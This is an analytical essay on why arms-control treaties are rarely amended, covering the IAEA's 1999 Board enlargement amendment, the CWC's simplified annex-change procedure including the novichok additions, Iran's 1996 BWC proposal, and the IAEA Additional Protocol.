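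The amendment offers these 17 states a guaranteed place in an area as well as a larger Board. Uzbekistan accepted it in July 2023 and Turkmenistan in October 2024. But the campaign is difficult in practice because every groupless state that joins an area competes with its existing members for seats. Jordan argued in 1999 that the Middle East and South Asia needed eight extra seats partly because so many Central Asian countries had joined the Agency.

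### The count of acceptances

Malta accepted the amendment within three months. Canada, Japan, Morocco, Pakistan and Slovenia, which had done the most to negotiate it, were also among the first, all accepting in 2000. By the end of 2004, 41 states had accepted, and another 19 did so over the next ten years, bringing the total to 60. No other state accepted until San Marino in June 2018.

The IAEA counted 68 acceptances in June 2025, when the amendment needed 120. Niger accepted it in December 2025 and Senegal on 8 April 2026. These are the latest acceptances listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, which added Senegal on 30 April 2026. Over the same period, the Maldives and Timor-Leste joined the Agency, raising the number needed to 122, so the amendment was still 52 acceptances short.

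The amendment gained ten acceptances between Colombia's in August 2014 and Senegal's in April 2026, or a little under one a year. At that pace, the 52 still needed would take about 60 years. This is only an illustration, and the result depends on the period chosen. Six of the ten acceptances came in the roughly two and a half years after the 2023 resolution. At that faster pace, the 52 would take about 22 years, provided that no other state joined the Agency.

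The Agency has tried to speed up acceptance of the amendment. The Director General raises it in meetings with governments, and the legal office offers help with legislation. In 2024 the Agency took part in an event that member states organised at the General Conference to promote the amendment. The Director General also reports on progress, usually every two years, and had issued fourteen reports by 2025. The Conference responds by encouraging members to accept the amendment "as soon as possible".

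### Which states are missing?

The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment. The United States is also the depositary, the state that receives the other members' acceptances. None of the four appears to have explained its position publicly, so their statements in 1999 are the best clue to their reasons.

The United States told the Board that it regarded enlargement as a "reluctant political compromise". It considered the existing Board democratic and fair, but agreed to the new seats for the sake of the excluded state and of countries that wanted to serve more often. In 1987 it had circulated a paper on the drawbacks of a 44-member Board, which included higher costs, more difficulty reaching consensus and a shift from executive work to legislating. Russia wanted no more than six extra seats because it thought a compact Board worked better.

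It is harder to explain why China and India have not accepted the amendment. China favoured seven new seats, but it welcomed the decision to add eight and hoped that all countries would be flexible in accepting the amendment. India had wanted only a small increase, but it recognised Israel's right to belong to a regional group and told the Board to disregard rumours that India would be an obstacle.

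All four have held designated seats on the Board for decades and would expect to keep them. They would gain nothing from the amendment, which would add eight seats and reduce each member's share of the votes from one in 35 to one in 43. But the same is true of France and the United Kingdom, which accepted it in 2001. Canada accepted within a year, even though it thought two or three extra seats would be ideal.

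The states that have not accepted the amendment also include some of its strongest supporters. Of the five countries that opened the campaign for more seats in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted it, but Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. Sudan, which submitted the African group's own amendment in 1997, has not accepted it either.

All 27 members of the European Union have accepted the amendment, although the EU had seen no need for it. Forty of the 70 acceptances come from Europe and only ten from Africa, where the Agency has more than 40 members. A government's view of the amendment is therefore a poor guide to whether it has accepted it. European foreign ministries probably have more staff for routine treaty business, and EU members may also have felt bound by a common position.

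When 99 states voted for the resolution in 2023, only 64 states had accepted the amendment, so at least 35 of those voting in favor were calling for a step they had not taken themselves. China and the United States co-sponsored the resolution.

### How much does the growing membership explain?

The Agency had about 128 members on 1 October 1999, based on the accession dates in the Dutch Treaty Database. Two-thirds of that is 86, so the 70 acceptances would not have met even the original target.

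Membership growth since 1999 has made the two-thirds threshold harder to reach, because only three of the roughly 54 states that joined later (Honduras, San Marino and Turkmenistan) have accepted the amendment. The other 67 acceptances come from states that were already members in 1999, and they fall 19 short of two-thirds of that group. The amendment now needs 52 more acceptances. Membership growth accounts for about 33 of these, and the other 19 would be missing even if no state had joined since 1999.

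The 1999 amendment has also gained acceptances much more slowly than the earlier amendments did. The 1970 amendment collected about 69 in 32 months. The 1999 amendment received its 69th, from Niger, after 26 years, although many more states could have accepted it. It took until November 2009 to reach even the 50 or so acceptances that were enough for an earlier amendment in 1963. Growth in the Agency's membership can explain why the same number of acceptances is no longer enough, but not why it took so much longer to reach.

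New members may have less reason to care about this amendment, because the Agency has grown so much that a small state that joined last year would still wait a long time for a seat on the Board. In 1973 about a third of the members had a seat. With 35 seats for 182 members, the share is now 19 per cent, and the amendment would raise it to 24 per cent by increasing the number of seats to 43.

### The budget amendment as a comparison

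The General Conference approved the amendment to Article XIV.A at the same meeting, on the committee's recommendation, and the record shows no debate. The amendment would replace the Statute's yearly budget with a two-year one. It would not take a seat from any state or require any regional group to admit new members, and it has no equivalent of paragraph K.

The budget amendment has slightly fewer acceptances than the amendment on the Board. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists 62. If disputes over Israel and seat shares were the main obstacle to acceptance, the budget amendment should be well ahead.

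Judging by the dates, most governments seem to have treated the two amendments as a single routine matter. Fifty-six states have accepted both, and 51 of those deposited the two acceptances on the same day. Another 106 of the Agency's 182 members have accepted neither.

The comparison has weaknesses. With nothing at stake, the amendment on two-year budgets has no opponents, but nobody has campaigned for it the way Kazakhstan has for the regional groups. It is also much less urgent because the IAEA already produces a programme and budget document that covers two years, most recently 2026–2027. Nor can we tell from the figures whether governments are indifferent or quietly reluctant, because a government that disliked the larger Board might have accepted neither amendment.

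Twenty states have accepted only one of the two amendments. Fourteen, including Israel and Morocco, accepted the amendment on the Board. The other six, Australia, Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Seychelles and Syria, accepted only the budget amendment. Iran and Syria had objected to paragraph K in 1999, and Syria had said it would have legal difficulties in accepting the amendment. Ecuador had spoken for the disappointed Latin American group. These three at least completed the paperwork for the budget amendment, so their failure to accept the Board amendment looks deliberate. They are the clearest cases of opposition in the record, which contains very few.

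### Did the losers hold it back?

Latin America has the strongest case that the amendment would leave it worse off. It now holds five elected seats and at least one designated seat, which gives it at least 6 of the Board's 35 seats, or 17 per cent. Under the amendment it would hold four elected seats, two designated seats and half of a shared seat, or 6.5 of 43 (15 per cent). The group had said throughout the negotiations that its relative share must not fall.

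On the day the amendment was adopted, Ecuador, speaking for the group, told the Conference that the result did not meet all of the group's expectations. Chile went further and accused the organisers of reviving a proposal that the group had already rejected in the Board. Neither country has accepted the amendment.

But Argentina, which had ruled out any loss of relative representation, accepted the amendment in 2002, followed by Mexico in 2003 and Brazil in 2007. Nine Latin American states have accepted it, almost as many as in Africa, although Africa has many more members and would gain two guaranteed seats. Resentment over seat shares therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though it may explain Chile and Ecuador.

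### How much does the grouping condition explain?

The dispute over Israel has had a clearer effect on which states accept the amendment. The four Arab states that have accepted it, Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, all belong to the African area, which Israel would not join. None of the eleven Arab members in the Middle East and South Asia area has accepted it, and neither has Iran. Those governments would have to share their group and its seats with Israel.

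If all twelve accepted the amendment, it would have 82 acceptances and still need 40 more. Governments far from the Middle East could be holding back because they doubt that the list will ever pass and see no point in ratifying a text that may stay blocked. But governments have neglected the budget amendment just as much, which counts against this explanation.

The condition will matter more if enough states accept the amendment. The Conference would then have to vote on an actual list that places Israel in one of the eight groups. The general principle can win far more than 90 per cent of the vote, as it did in the 2023 resolution, with 99 states for and two against. Another 16 states abstained, but they gave up nothing by doing so because the resolution did not assign any state to a group. They might well vote against the list itself, and only four governments could block it in the Board.

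## Why has the CWC never been amended, although its annexes have changed?

The parties to the CWC have never held an Amendment Conference. The United Nations' status list for the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, records some early corrections to the text and three sets of changes, all to the annexes. A proposed amendment that fewer than a third of the parties supported might not appear on that list, but no government is known to have submitted one.

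The annexes are much easier to change. Article XV has a simplified procedure for technical changes, which need no ratification and take effect for every party on the same day. The slowest change took 600 days from the first proposal to legal effect, whereas the IAEA's 1999 amendments are still not in force after 27 years. Some official publications, including the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), call these changes amendments, but none went through the full amendment procedure.

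### How the simplified procedure works

The CWC has three annexes. The Annex on Chemicals contains the three Schedules, the Verification Annex sets out how declarations and inspections work, and the Confidentiality Annex protects the information that states hand over. Under paragraph 4 of *Article XV*, states can change most of this material through the simplified procedure if the change concerns only administrative or technical matters. Any change to the Annex on Chemicals must use this procedure.

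Only a party may propose a change. It sends the text, with the information needed to assess it, to the Director-General, who promptly passes both on to all the parties, the Executive Council and the depositary. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate how it would affect the convention.

The Executive Council has 90 days from receipt of the proposal to recommend approval or rejection. It must also consider whether the change is really administrative or technical. Once the parties receive the recommendation, they have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to approve the change or to reject it.

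The Director-General notifies the parties of the result. An approved change takes effect 180 days later, unless the Council has recommended a different period or the Conference has decided on one. An uncontested proposal that used all the time allowed at each stage would therefore take effect after about 360 days.

Lawyers call this kind of rule tacit acceptance, because a change binds every party that doesn't object within a set time. Under some treaties, a state that objects exempts itself from the change. Under the CWC, an objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, whose decision binds everyone, including the objector. Under Article VIII, the Conference should seek consensus on matters of substance. One state can delay a technical change but can't veto it, because if another 24 hours of effort fail to produce consensus, the Conference can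 decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

### What the procedure cannot change

The simplified procedure applies only to the annexes, so it can't be used to change the bans, the definition of a chemical weapon or the basic duty to admit inspectors. Article XV also excludes some parts of the annexes, mainly Part X of the Verification Annex, which covers challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice inspection of a site in another. It also excludes the definitions that relate only to those inspections, and two sections of the Confidentiality Annex: Section A, on the general principles for handling confidential information, and Section C, on protecting sensitive sites during inspections. The negotiators presumably didn't want the rules on foreign inspectors' access to military and commercial secrets to change because a government had missed a 90-day deadline.

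Article XV does not define "administrative or technical". The Council gives its view on whether a change qualifies, and the Conference decides if a party objects. A technical change can still have serious consequences. Adding a chemical to Schedule 1, for example, would require states working with it to declare their facilities and open them to inspection. States already have those duties for other chemicals under Article VI, so the change only extends them to one more chemical. An entirely new kind of duty would be much harder to present as technical.

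### The changes to the Verification Annex

The parties have approved four proposals under the procedure. Two of them, both adding chemicals to Schedule 1, took effect together in 2020, so the United Nations lists only three sets of changes.

| Change | Provision | Council's recommendation | Objection | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter notice for small transfers of saxitoxin | Verification Annex, Part VI, paragraph 5 bis | Approve, 15 January 1999 | None | 31 October 1999 |
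| Conversion of former weapons plants by late joiners | Verification Annex, Part V, paragraph 72 bis | Approve, 14 October 2004 | None reported | By 31 January 2005 |
| Two families of novichok nerve agents | Schedule 1 | Approve, 14 January 2019 | Russia | 7 June 2020 |
| Russia's list of nerve agents | Schedule 1 | Reject, 25 February 2019 | Burundi | 7 June 2020 |

The first change dealt with a problem in food safety. Saxitoxin is a Schedule 1 poison that accumulates in shellfish during "red tides" of toxic plankton. More than 30 countries tested shellfish for this type of poisoning in 1998, and their laboratories needed tiny amounts of pure saxitoxin to calibrate the tests. The Verification Annex required 30 days' notice before a Schedule 1 chemical moved between countries, so deliveries that had once taken days could take six to eight weeks, according to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar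 on Saxitoxin* (1998). Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement that the notice period put lives at risk. They thought transfers of less than five milligrams would meet the urgent needs, and one supplier's standard package contained 0.36 milligrams.

About two weeks after the seminar, the Executive Council adopted an interim guideline on saxitoxin transfers, to last 270 days, rather than wait for the treaty to change. On 15 January 1999 it recommended a change, proposed by Canada, that would let parties give notice of a medical or diagnostic transfer of five milligrams or less at the time of the transfer. No party objected. The Council extended its guideline in April because the change would not take effect until 31 October, as the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (1999) explains.

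In November 1998 Canada and the United Kingdom made a related proposal to change the rules on retransfers of saxitoxin (shipments onward from the country that first received it). The Council could not reach consensus, and the two governments withdrew the proposal the following February.

The second change to the Verification Annex helped Libya, which joined the CWC in January 2004 and wanted to convert a former chemical weapons plant to make vaccines and medicines for diseases such as HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis. The convention had permitted such conversions only in the first six years after it entered into force, and that period ended in April 2003. The new paragraph gives a state that joins late up to six years from its own entry into the treaty. Inspectors would keep checking the Libyan factory for ten years after the conversion.

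The Council recommended this change on 14 October 2004, and it was in force by 31 January 2005, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Chemical Weapons Convention Enters into Force* (2005). Those 109 days are too few to fit both the 90-day objection period and the usual 180-day wait, so the Council presumably recommended a shorter wait.

Both changes relaxed a rule and demanded nothing new from any party, which probably explains why nobody objected.

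### The 2019 additions to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or because it had lost control of its materials. Russia rejected the accusation. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, one of the novichoks, which Soviet scientists had reportedly developed during the Cold War. A second exposure on 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, killed one person.

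The general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use the chemical as a weapon. But because it was not in any Schedule, states making it for legitimate purposes did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical, and routine inspections did not cover it.

Claims about novichoks had circulated for years. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but had no way to verify them. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, dates the first suggestion of using Article XV to 4 April 2018, when Guatemala raised it in the Council. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft changes to the Schedules. But the Director-General had no power to propose changes, so the process could not start until a party submitted a text.

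On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Each family was defined by a general formula with several variable parts, so the proposal covered a very large number of related compounds, including many that nobody had made. The Director-General delivered his evaluation on 14 December, one day before the deadline. On 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day limit, the Council decided by consensus to recommend approval. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

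Russia had submitted its own proposal, a package of five items, in late November. The Technical Secretariat concluded that one of the five did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Largely for that reason, the Council voted on 25 February to recommend rejecting the whole package.

On 9 April, with about five days left to object, Russia challenged the recommendation to approve the joint proposal, and Burundi challenged the one to reject Russia's package. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference's session in November. The three sponsors and Russia held talks in the meantime, and in September Russia submitted a modified version of its proposal that took account of the Director-General's evaluation.

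The four governments never agreed on a single text. Instead, the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, "under a single gavel stroke", as Kelle describes it. Decision C-24/DEC.4 contains the joint proposal and C-24/DEC.5 the Russian one. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia shifted its position after the other states accepted Russia's additions.

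The sponsors conceded fairly little by accepting them. The joint proposal already covered two of the four numbered items in Russia's final version, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) mentions the chemicals from those two items only as examples within the two families. The other two items added one more novichok-type agent and a group of nerve agents called carbamates.

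The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December 2019, and both decisions took effect 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. (Kelle gives 20 June, but the OPCW's notices give 7 June.) They took effect about 20 months (600 days) after the joint proposal and 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Without an objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about mid-October 2019, so the dispute delayed it by roughly eight months.

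The additions created work for some governments. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility had to declare the facility by 2 October 2020 if it meant to continue in 2021. The facility would then receive an initial inspection, and the state would need a facility agreement with the OPCW. The convention has no explicit rules on declaring newly listed chemicals, so the Secretariat worked out this deadline from the existing rules on Schedule 1 facilities.

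The new list was soon out of date. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent that was not in any Schedule. Its structure combined features of several chemicals added in June, but it fell outside the families those additions covered.

### Why Canada gives a later date

The Canada Treaty Series lists the 2019 changes as entering into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after they took effect for all parties, and does not explain the gap. Article XV does not let a party choose its own date, and Canada is unlikely to have disputed the date set for all parties, since it had co-sponsored one of the two proposals.

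The later date most likely marks a step in Canadian law. Canada's Act implementing the CWC, the *Loi de mise en œuvre de la Convention sur les armes chimiques*, defines the convention "as amended from time to time pursuant to Article XV". The 2021 text also requires amendments to be published. Publication may therefore explain the February date, though no official source confirms this.

The OPCW expects governments to make such changes through their own constitutional processes, which they do at different speeds. India's Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2020) issued its notification in May 2020, to take effect on 7 June. The United States published its new rules in the Federal Register on 7 January 2021, under the title *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021).

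States also wrote the saxitoxin change into national law at different times. Finland timed its new law to coincide with the change on 31 October 1999, but some other states were still amending theirs in January 2000, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). A government paper on the legal website umwelt-online shows that Germany was still amending its law in 2003.

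National treaty registers can be misleading on this point. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI of The Annex on Implementation* says the saxitoxin change entered into force on 9 March 2000 and lists New Zealand as "Not Party". In the United Nations' record, corrections to the text took effect on that date. New Zealand joined the CWC in 1996, so the change has applied to it since October 1999. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so a state that is slow to update its law still owes the new duty to the other parties.

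### Why nobody has tried a full amendment

Governments have rarely needed to amend the CWC to deal with new weapons, because the general purpose criterion already covers new poisons and the simplified procedure can add them to the Schedules. After Salisbury, no party had to argue that the ban itself should change. Kelle's main recommendation after the Navalny case was only that the parties reaffirm and clarify the criterion at their 2023 Review Conference.

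This explanation works less well for disputes about the convention's other rules. For example, states have disagreed for years about the use of incapacitating chemicals in law enforcement, and listing more chemicals would not settle that. They have dealt with this and other problems, such as attributing attacks and extending destruction deadlines, through decisions of the OPCW's governing bodies. Some of those decisions were bitterly contested, so the parties saw a need for new rules. They still did not propose an amendment, probably in large part because any one party could have defeated it by voting against it.

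The 2019 case suggests how much the veto matters. Russia's objection sent the joint proposal to a Conference that could, as a last resort, have approved it by a two-thirds vote, so Russia had a reason to settle for having its own list included. At an Amendment Conference, Russia could have defeated the proposal alone. It might not have used that veto, since it never argued that novichoks should stay off the Schedules, and a public vote against listing them would have been embarrassing. But the sponsors would have had to negotiate knowing they could not outvote it.

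Ratification would have been a further obstacle. Germany took more than three years to write the saxitoxin change into its law, even though it was minor and nobody opposed it. That delay affected only Germany's own rules because the change was made under the simplified procedure. Under the full procedure, a similar delay in any state that had voted yes would have held up the amendment for all parties.

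Governments also have reason to fear that an Amendment Conference would reopen old arguments. The declarations that several states attached to their ratifications show what they might ask for. China, Iran and Pakistan called for an end to chemical export controls that they considered inconsistent with the convention, and China and Pakistan also warned against the abuse of challenge inspections. Iran listed restrictions on the chemical trade among its possible grounds for withdrawal. Countries that rely on export controls to keep chemicals away from weapons programmes would be very unlikely to give them up in exchange for an amendment on something else.

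An Amendment Conference considers a particular text, but any party may submit an amendment of its own and refuse to support the first text unless the others accept the second, even if the sponsors try to keep other subjects out. Russia similarly answered the joint proposal with a rival list, and the sponsors in 2019 could accept that bargain because Russia wanted only a few more nerve agents on the Schedule. At an Amendment Conference, any of the 193 parties could demand something in return for its support.

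## What happened when Iran proposed amending the BWC?

In November 1996 Iran asked the other parties to the BWC to add a ban on the use of biological weapons to the treaty. They never voted on the proposal, but they declared that the convention already banned use. This gave Iran most of what it had asked for without changing the text.

### What Article I leaves out

Article I bans acquiring and keeping biological weapons but doesn't mention using them, and neither does the convention's full title. The BWC leaves use to an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and "bacteriological" weapons in war. Under Article VIII, nothing in the BWC weakens states' obligations under the Protocol.

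Goldblat's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997) explains why this arrangement was unsatisfactory. At the start of 1997 the BWC had 140 parties and the Protocol only 132, so at least eight BWC parties had not joined the Protocol. Others had joined it with reservations, which limit what a state agrees to. Some had kept the right to use the banned weapons against states outside the Protocol, or in retaliation against a party that broke it. In Goldblat's view, Article VIII preserved these reservations along with the Protocol's obligations.

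If a state with such a reservation were attacked with anthrax, the Protocol would allow it to reply in kind, but the BWC forbids it to have any anthrax weapons. The right to retaliate was therefore useless to a state that obeyed the BWC. The reservations still suggested that some governments thought using biological weapons could be lawful, and that they might want the means to do so. When China joined the BWC in 1984, it called the lack of an explicit ban on use a defect that the parties should correct "at an appropriate time".

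The CWC had already avoided the problem by including use in both its list of banned acts and its title. Iran also had a particular reason to care, because Iraq had attacked it with chemical weapons in the 1980s despite belonging to the Geneva Protocol.

### The proposal at the Fourth Review Conference

The Fourth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 25 November 1996. The United Nations (1996) counted 138 parties, 77 of which attended. At the first meeting, Iran's delegate said his government had officially submitted an amendment and wanted a special agenda item for it, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record (Partial) of the 1st Meeting* (1996). The conference's president, the British diplomat Sir Michael Weston, suggested consultations first, and nobody objected. Iran eventually got a sub-item under "Other matters", which appears in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fourth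 Review Conference* (1996).

The conference had little time to consider Iran's proposal. The UN's library catalogue lists Iran's *A proposal* (1996) as a single page dated 28 November. That was the second of three days for the committee going through the convention article by article, and it reviewed the preamble and Articles XI to XV together. The organisers had cut the conference from three weeks to two. At the close, India's delegate and Weston wondered whether that had left enough time for the review.

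Delegates agreed that nobody should be free to use biological weapons, but disagreed about whether the text needed to change. According to the United Nations' *Conference on Biological Weapons Convention Reviews Report of Committee of the Whole* (1996), some thought that the bans on development and stockpiling already amounted to a ban on use in practice, while others wanted an explicit ban to prevent any confusion. Egypt said it was concerned by the lack of an explicit ban, but it had signed the convention without ratifying it and so had no part in the conference's decisions. Belgium announced that it was withdrawing its reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which dealt with part of the problem without amending the BWC.

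According to Goldblat, many states opposed the amendment because they feared other provisions would come up for renegotiation too. Some also worried that any party that did not accept the amendment might appear to condone the use of biological weapons in some circumstances.

This second worry was serious. If 70 of the 138 parties had accepted the amendment, it would have taken effect for them and left the other 68 with the old text. Any of those 68 could then have argued that the old text permitted the use of biological weapons, since otherwise nobody would have needed to amend it. The amendment could therefore have strengthened the doubt it was meant to remove.

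On 2 December the UN Legal Counsel's office in New York sent the conference a one-page fax about the proposal, which the UN's library lists as *Facsimile dated 96/12/02* (1996). Someone had presumably asked how to handle an amendment, because Article XI prescribes no procedure.

### What the Final Declaration did with it

The parties adopted their conclusions by consensus on 6 December. In the United Nations' *Final Declaration* (1996), four paragraphs under Article XI deal with the proposal and with amendments in general:

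- The conference noted that Iran had formally proposed to amend Article I and the title.
- It recorded that the depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) were notifying all parties, and encouraged parties to send them their views on whether the convention needed amending.
- It asked the depositaries to take whatever measures a majority of the parties requested, which could include calling a conference to decide on the proposal.
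- It declared that states should in principle apply Article XI "in such a way as not to affect the universality of the Convention".

The third paragraph set a condition that was hard to meet. A majority of the 138 parties is 70, so nearly all of the 77 parties in the room would have had to ask for a conference, or dozens of absent governments would have had to write in. Iran therefore needed as many states to get a conference as Article XI requires to bring an amendment into force. Under the CWC, by comparison, a third of the parties can bring about an Amendment Conference. The declaration also set no deadline for replies and assigned nobody to report the results.

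The sentence on universality is harder to interpret. In BWC documents, "universality" usually refers to the goal of every state joining, so the sentence may only mean that an amendment should not put off newcomers. But the parties may also have meant that an amendment should not divide existing members between the new text and the old, which happens whenever some parties decline one. On the second reading, supporters should wait until practically every party is ready to accept an amendment, although Article XI requires only a majority. The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, and the declaration could not remove a right that the treaty gives.

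In the same declaration, under Article I, the parties addressed the substance of Iran's complaint. They reaffirmed that a party's use of biological agents or toxins, "in any way and under any circumstances", for anything other than peaceful or protective purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". Reaffirming this implied that the convention had always banned use. They also declared that reservations allowing retaliation with biological weapons were "totally incompatible" with the convention, and called on states to withdraw them.

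### How far the interpretation met Iran's aim

The declaration had some advantages over the amendment. It needed no ratification, did not divide the parties into two groups, and avoided the risk of any state being seen to decline a ban on germ warfare. Goldblat thought a solemn declaration by all the parties "less objectionable than an amendment" and suggested wording nearly the same as the conference's.

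However, only 77 parties took part in 1996, so a lawyer could have questioned whether they spoke for the other 61. That objection has weakened because later conferences, including one with 103 parties in 2006, have repeated the statement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further and regards the ban on using biological weapons as customary law, which would also bind armed groups and states outside the BWC.

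Once the parties had agreed that use was illegal, governments had little reason to pursue an amendment. Iran could still argue that explicit words would be clearer, but it could no longer point to a gap that other parties defended. The remaining problem was some states' reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which those states could withdraw on their own.

Twenty years later some of those reservations still existed. Russia argued in August 2016 that keeping one was incompatible with belonging to the BWC, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Article-by-article review* (2016). The United States agreed that this was true of any reservation that left a country free to make hostile use of items the BWC bans. The US reservation covers only chemical weapons.

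An agreed interpretation also requires consensus. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2001, a draft declaration extended the statement on use to cover states' actions "within their own territory". This could have mattered because the Geneva Protocol covers only war, and a government might use disease against its own population. *The Resumed Fifth BTWC Review Conference* (Pearson and Sims, 2002) lists the extended paragraph among those not yet agreed when the conference adjourned that December. The conference never issued a final declaration, and the parties left the phrase out when they restated the ban in 2006. The words "under any circumstances" probably cover use within a state's own territory anyway.

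### The proposal at later Review Conferences

Later conferences asked the parties to do less and less about the amendment. In 2006 the parties again noted Iran's proposal, along with Russia's statement that it had notified all of them. The depositaries were supposedly already doing this ten years earlier, so some delegations may have doubted that the notices had gone out. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2006) again encouraged parties to send in their views but no longer mentioned that a majority could call a conference.

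In 2011 the parties only recalled the proposal and Russia's statement, and dropped the invitation to send views. They also described Iran as having presented the proposal in 2006. Iran may have resubmitted it in 2006, since its delegation later spoke of "proposals" to earlier conferences, or the drafters may have got the date wrong. Both declarations kept the sentence on universality.

By then, the Non-Aligned Movement, to which Iran belongs, had adopted the language of the 1996 interpretation. Under Article I, Cuba suggested on the group's behalf that the conference reaffirm that the convention "effectively" prohibits use under all circumstances (United Nations, *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole*, 2011). The group was asking the parties to repeat a statement they had already made several times, not to change the treaty.

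Iran reminded delegates of its proposed amendment at the August 2016 preparatory meeting for the Eighth Review Conference. The Review Conference restated the ban on use in its final declaration.

The Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, did not agree on a statement on either subject. Its main committee spent eleven meetings on the article-by-article review without reaching consensus, and a draft final declaration failed on the last day, according to CBW Magazine's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). The president then removed the whole review from the outcome, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). BWPP reported that Iran had rejected most of a separate part of the draft, on future work, although the great majority of delegations supported that part.

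The failure in 2022 did not cancel the earlier understanding. A text put before the United Nations General Assembly in 2024 still welcomed the statements on use from the Fourth, Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Review Conferences.

### Is the amendment still open?

No Review Conference has rejected the proposal, and Iran does not appear to have withdrawn it. Article XI sets no time limit, so the proposal is probably still legally open. It would be harder to revive now, because a majority of the parties is now 95 states, up from 70.

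It is not publicly known how many governments sent their views to the depositaries. The declarations of 2006 and 2011 give no figure, and the parties never held a conference on the amendment. If 70 governments had asked for a conference, the later declarations would surely have mentioned it, so the response must have fallen short of a majority and may have been very small.

Iran now seems to have other priorities. In a December 2025 statement, it called on states to withdraw their reservations to the Geneva Protocol. Its paper for the BWC Working Group's ninth session in 2026 proposed a ban on attacking peaceful medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events. Iran could raise the amendment again at the next Review Conference, which is due by 2027 according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

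### A sensible shortcut or an unusable article?

The parties were probably right not to amend the BWC as Iran proposed. They had an easier way to reach the same result, and the amendment could have made the law less clear for any state that didn't accept it. Their decision doesn't show that they would refuse an amendment they needed.

The way they handled the proposal is less reassuring. A ban on using weapons that every party has already promised not to possess is among the easiest changes to defend in public, yet its supporters could not get a conference to consider it. Some of the objections had little to do with its content. The fears of reopening other provisions and of dividing the parties would apply to almost any amendment, and opponents can now quote the universality sentence to support the second objection.

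The 1996 solution also worked only because using a weapon normally means possessing it, which Article I already banned. Nothing in the convention implies a duty to declare laboratories or admit inspectors, so similar reasoning would not produce one. The parties that wanted such duties in 1996 did not propose adding them by amendment under Article XI. The Final Declaration that left Iran's amendment still needing a majority also called for faster work on a separate, legally binding instrument to strengthen the convention.

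## Have separate protocols added obligations where amendment did not?

Separate protocols have added obligations in one case. Since 1997 the IAEA has brought much more intrusive inspection rules into force for 144 states without amending its Statute, through a protocol that each state concludes separately. The BWC parties tried to negotiate a protocol too in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has been trying to revive the subject since 2022, but even if it succeeds, the immediate result on verification will be more talks.

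### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. In practice, inspectors visited the sites a government declared and checked its accounts of the material there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq, and its inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research complex they had been visiting routinely.

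The Agency's staff believed existing agreements allowed some of the possible remedies, such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material in places inspectors could already enter. These began after the Board of Governors considered them in 1995. The other remedies needed new legal authority from each state, and in May 1997 the Board approved a standard text for granting it, the Model Additional Protocol. The Statute did not need amending because Article III already let the Agency apply safeguards at a state's request.

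### What the Additional Protocol added

A state with an additional protocol must report on nuclear work even where no nuclear material is present. Its declarations cover uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) also lists research on the fuel cycle and exports of sensitive technology. Inspectors get multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so a government can't delay a visit by being slow to issue a visa.

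The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to many places that routine inspections did not cover. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They may also take environmental samples. A few microscopic particles can reveal that somebody enriched uranium in a room, even after the equipment has gone. The host may hide commercial secrets, but it must still let the inspectors resolve the question that prompted the visit.

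These rights help the Agency look for things a state has not declared. When planning its inspections, the Agency works out how a state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), complementary access is particularly important for checking the undeclared steps on those routes.

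### One state at a time

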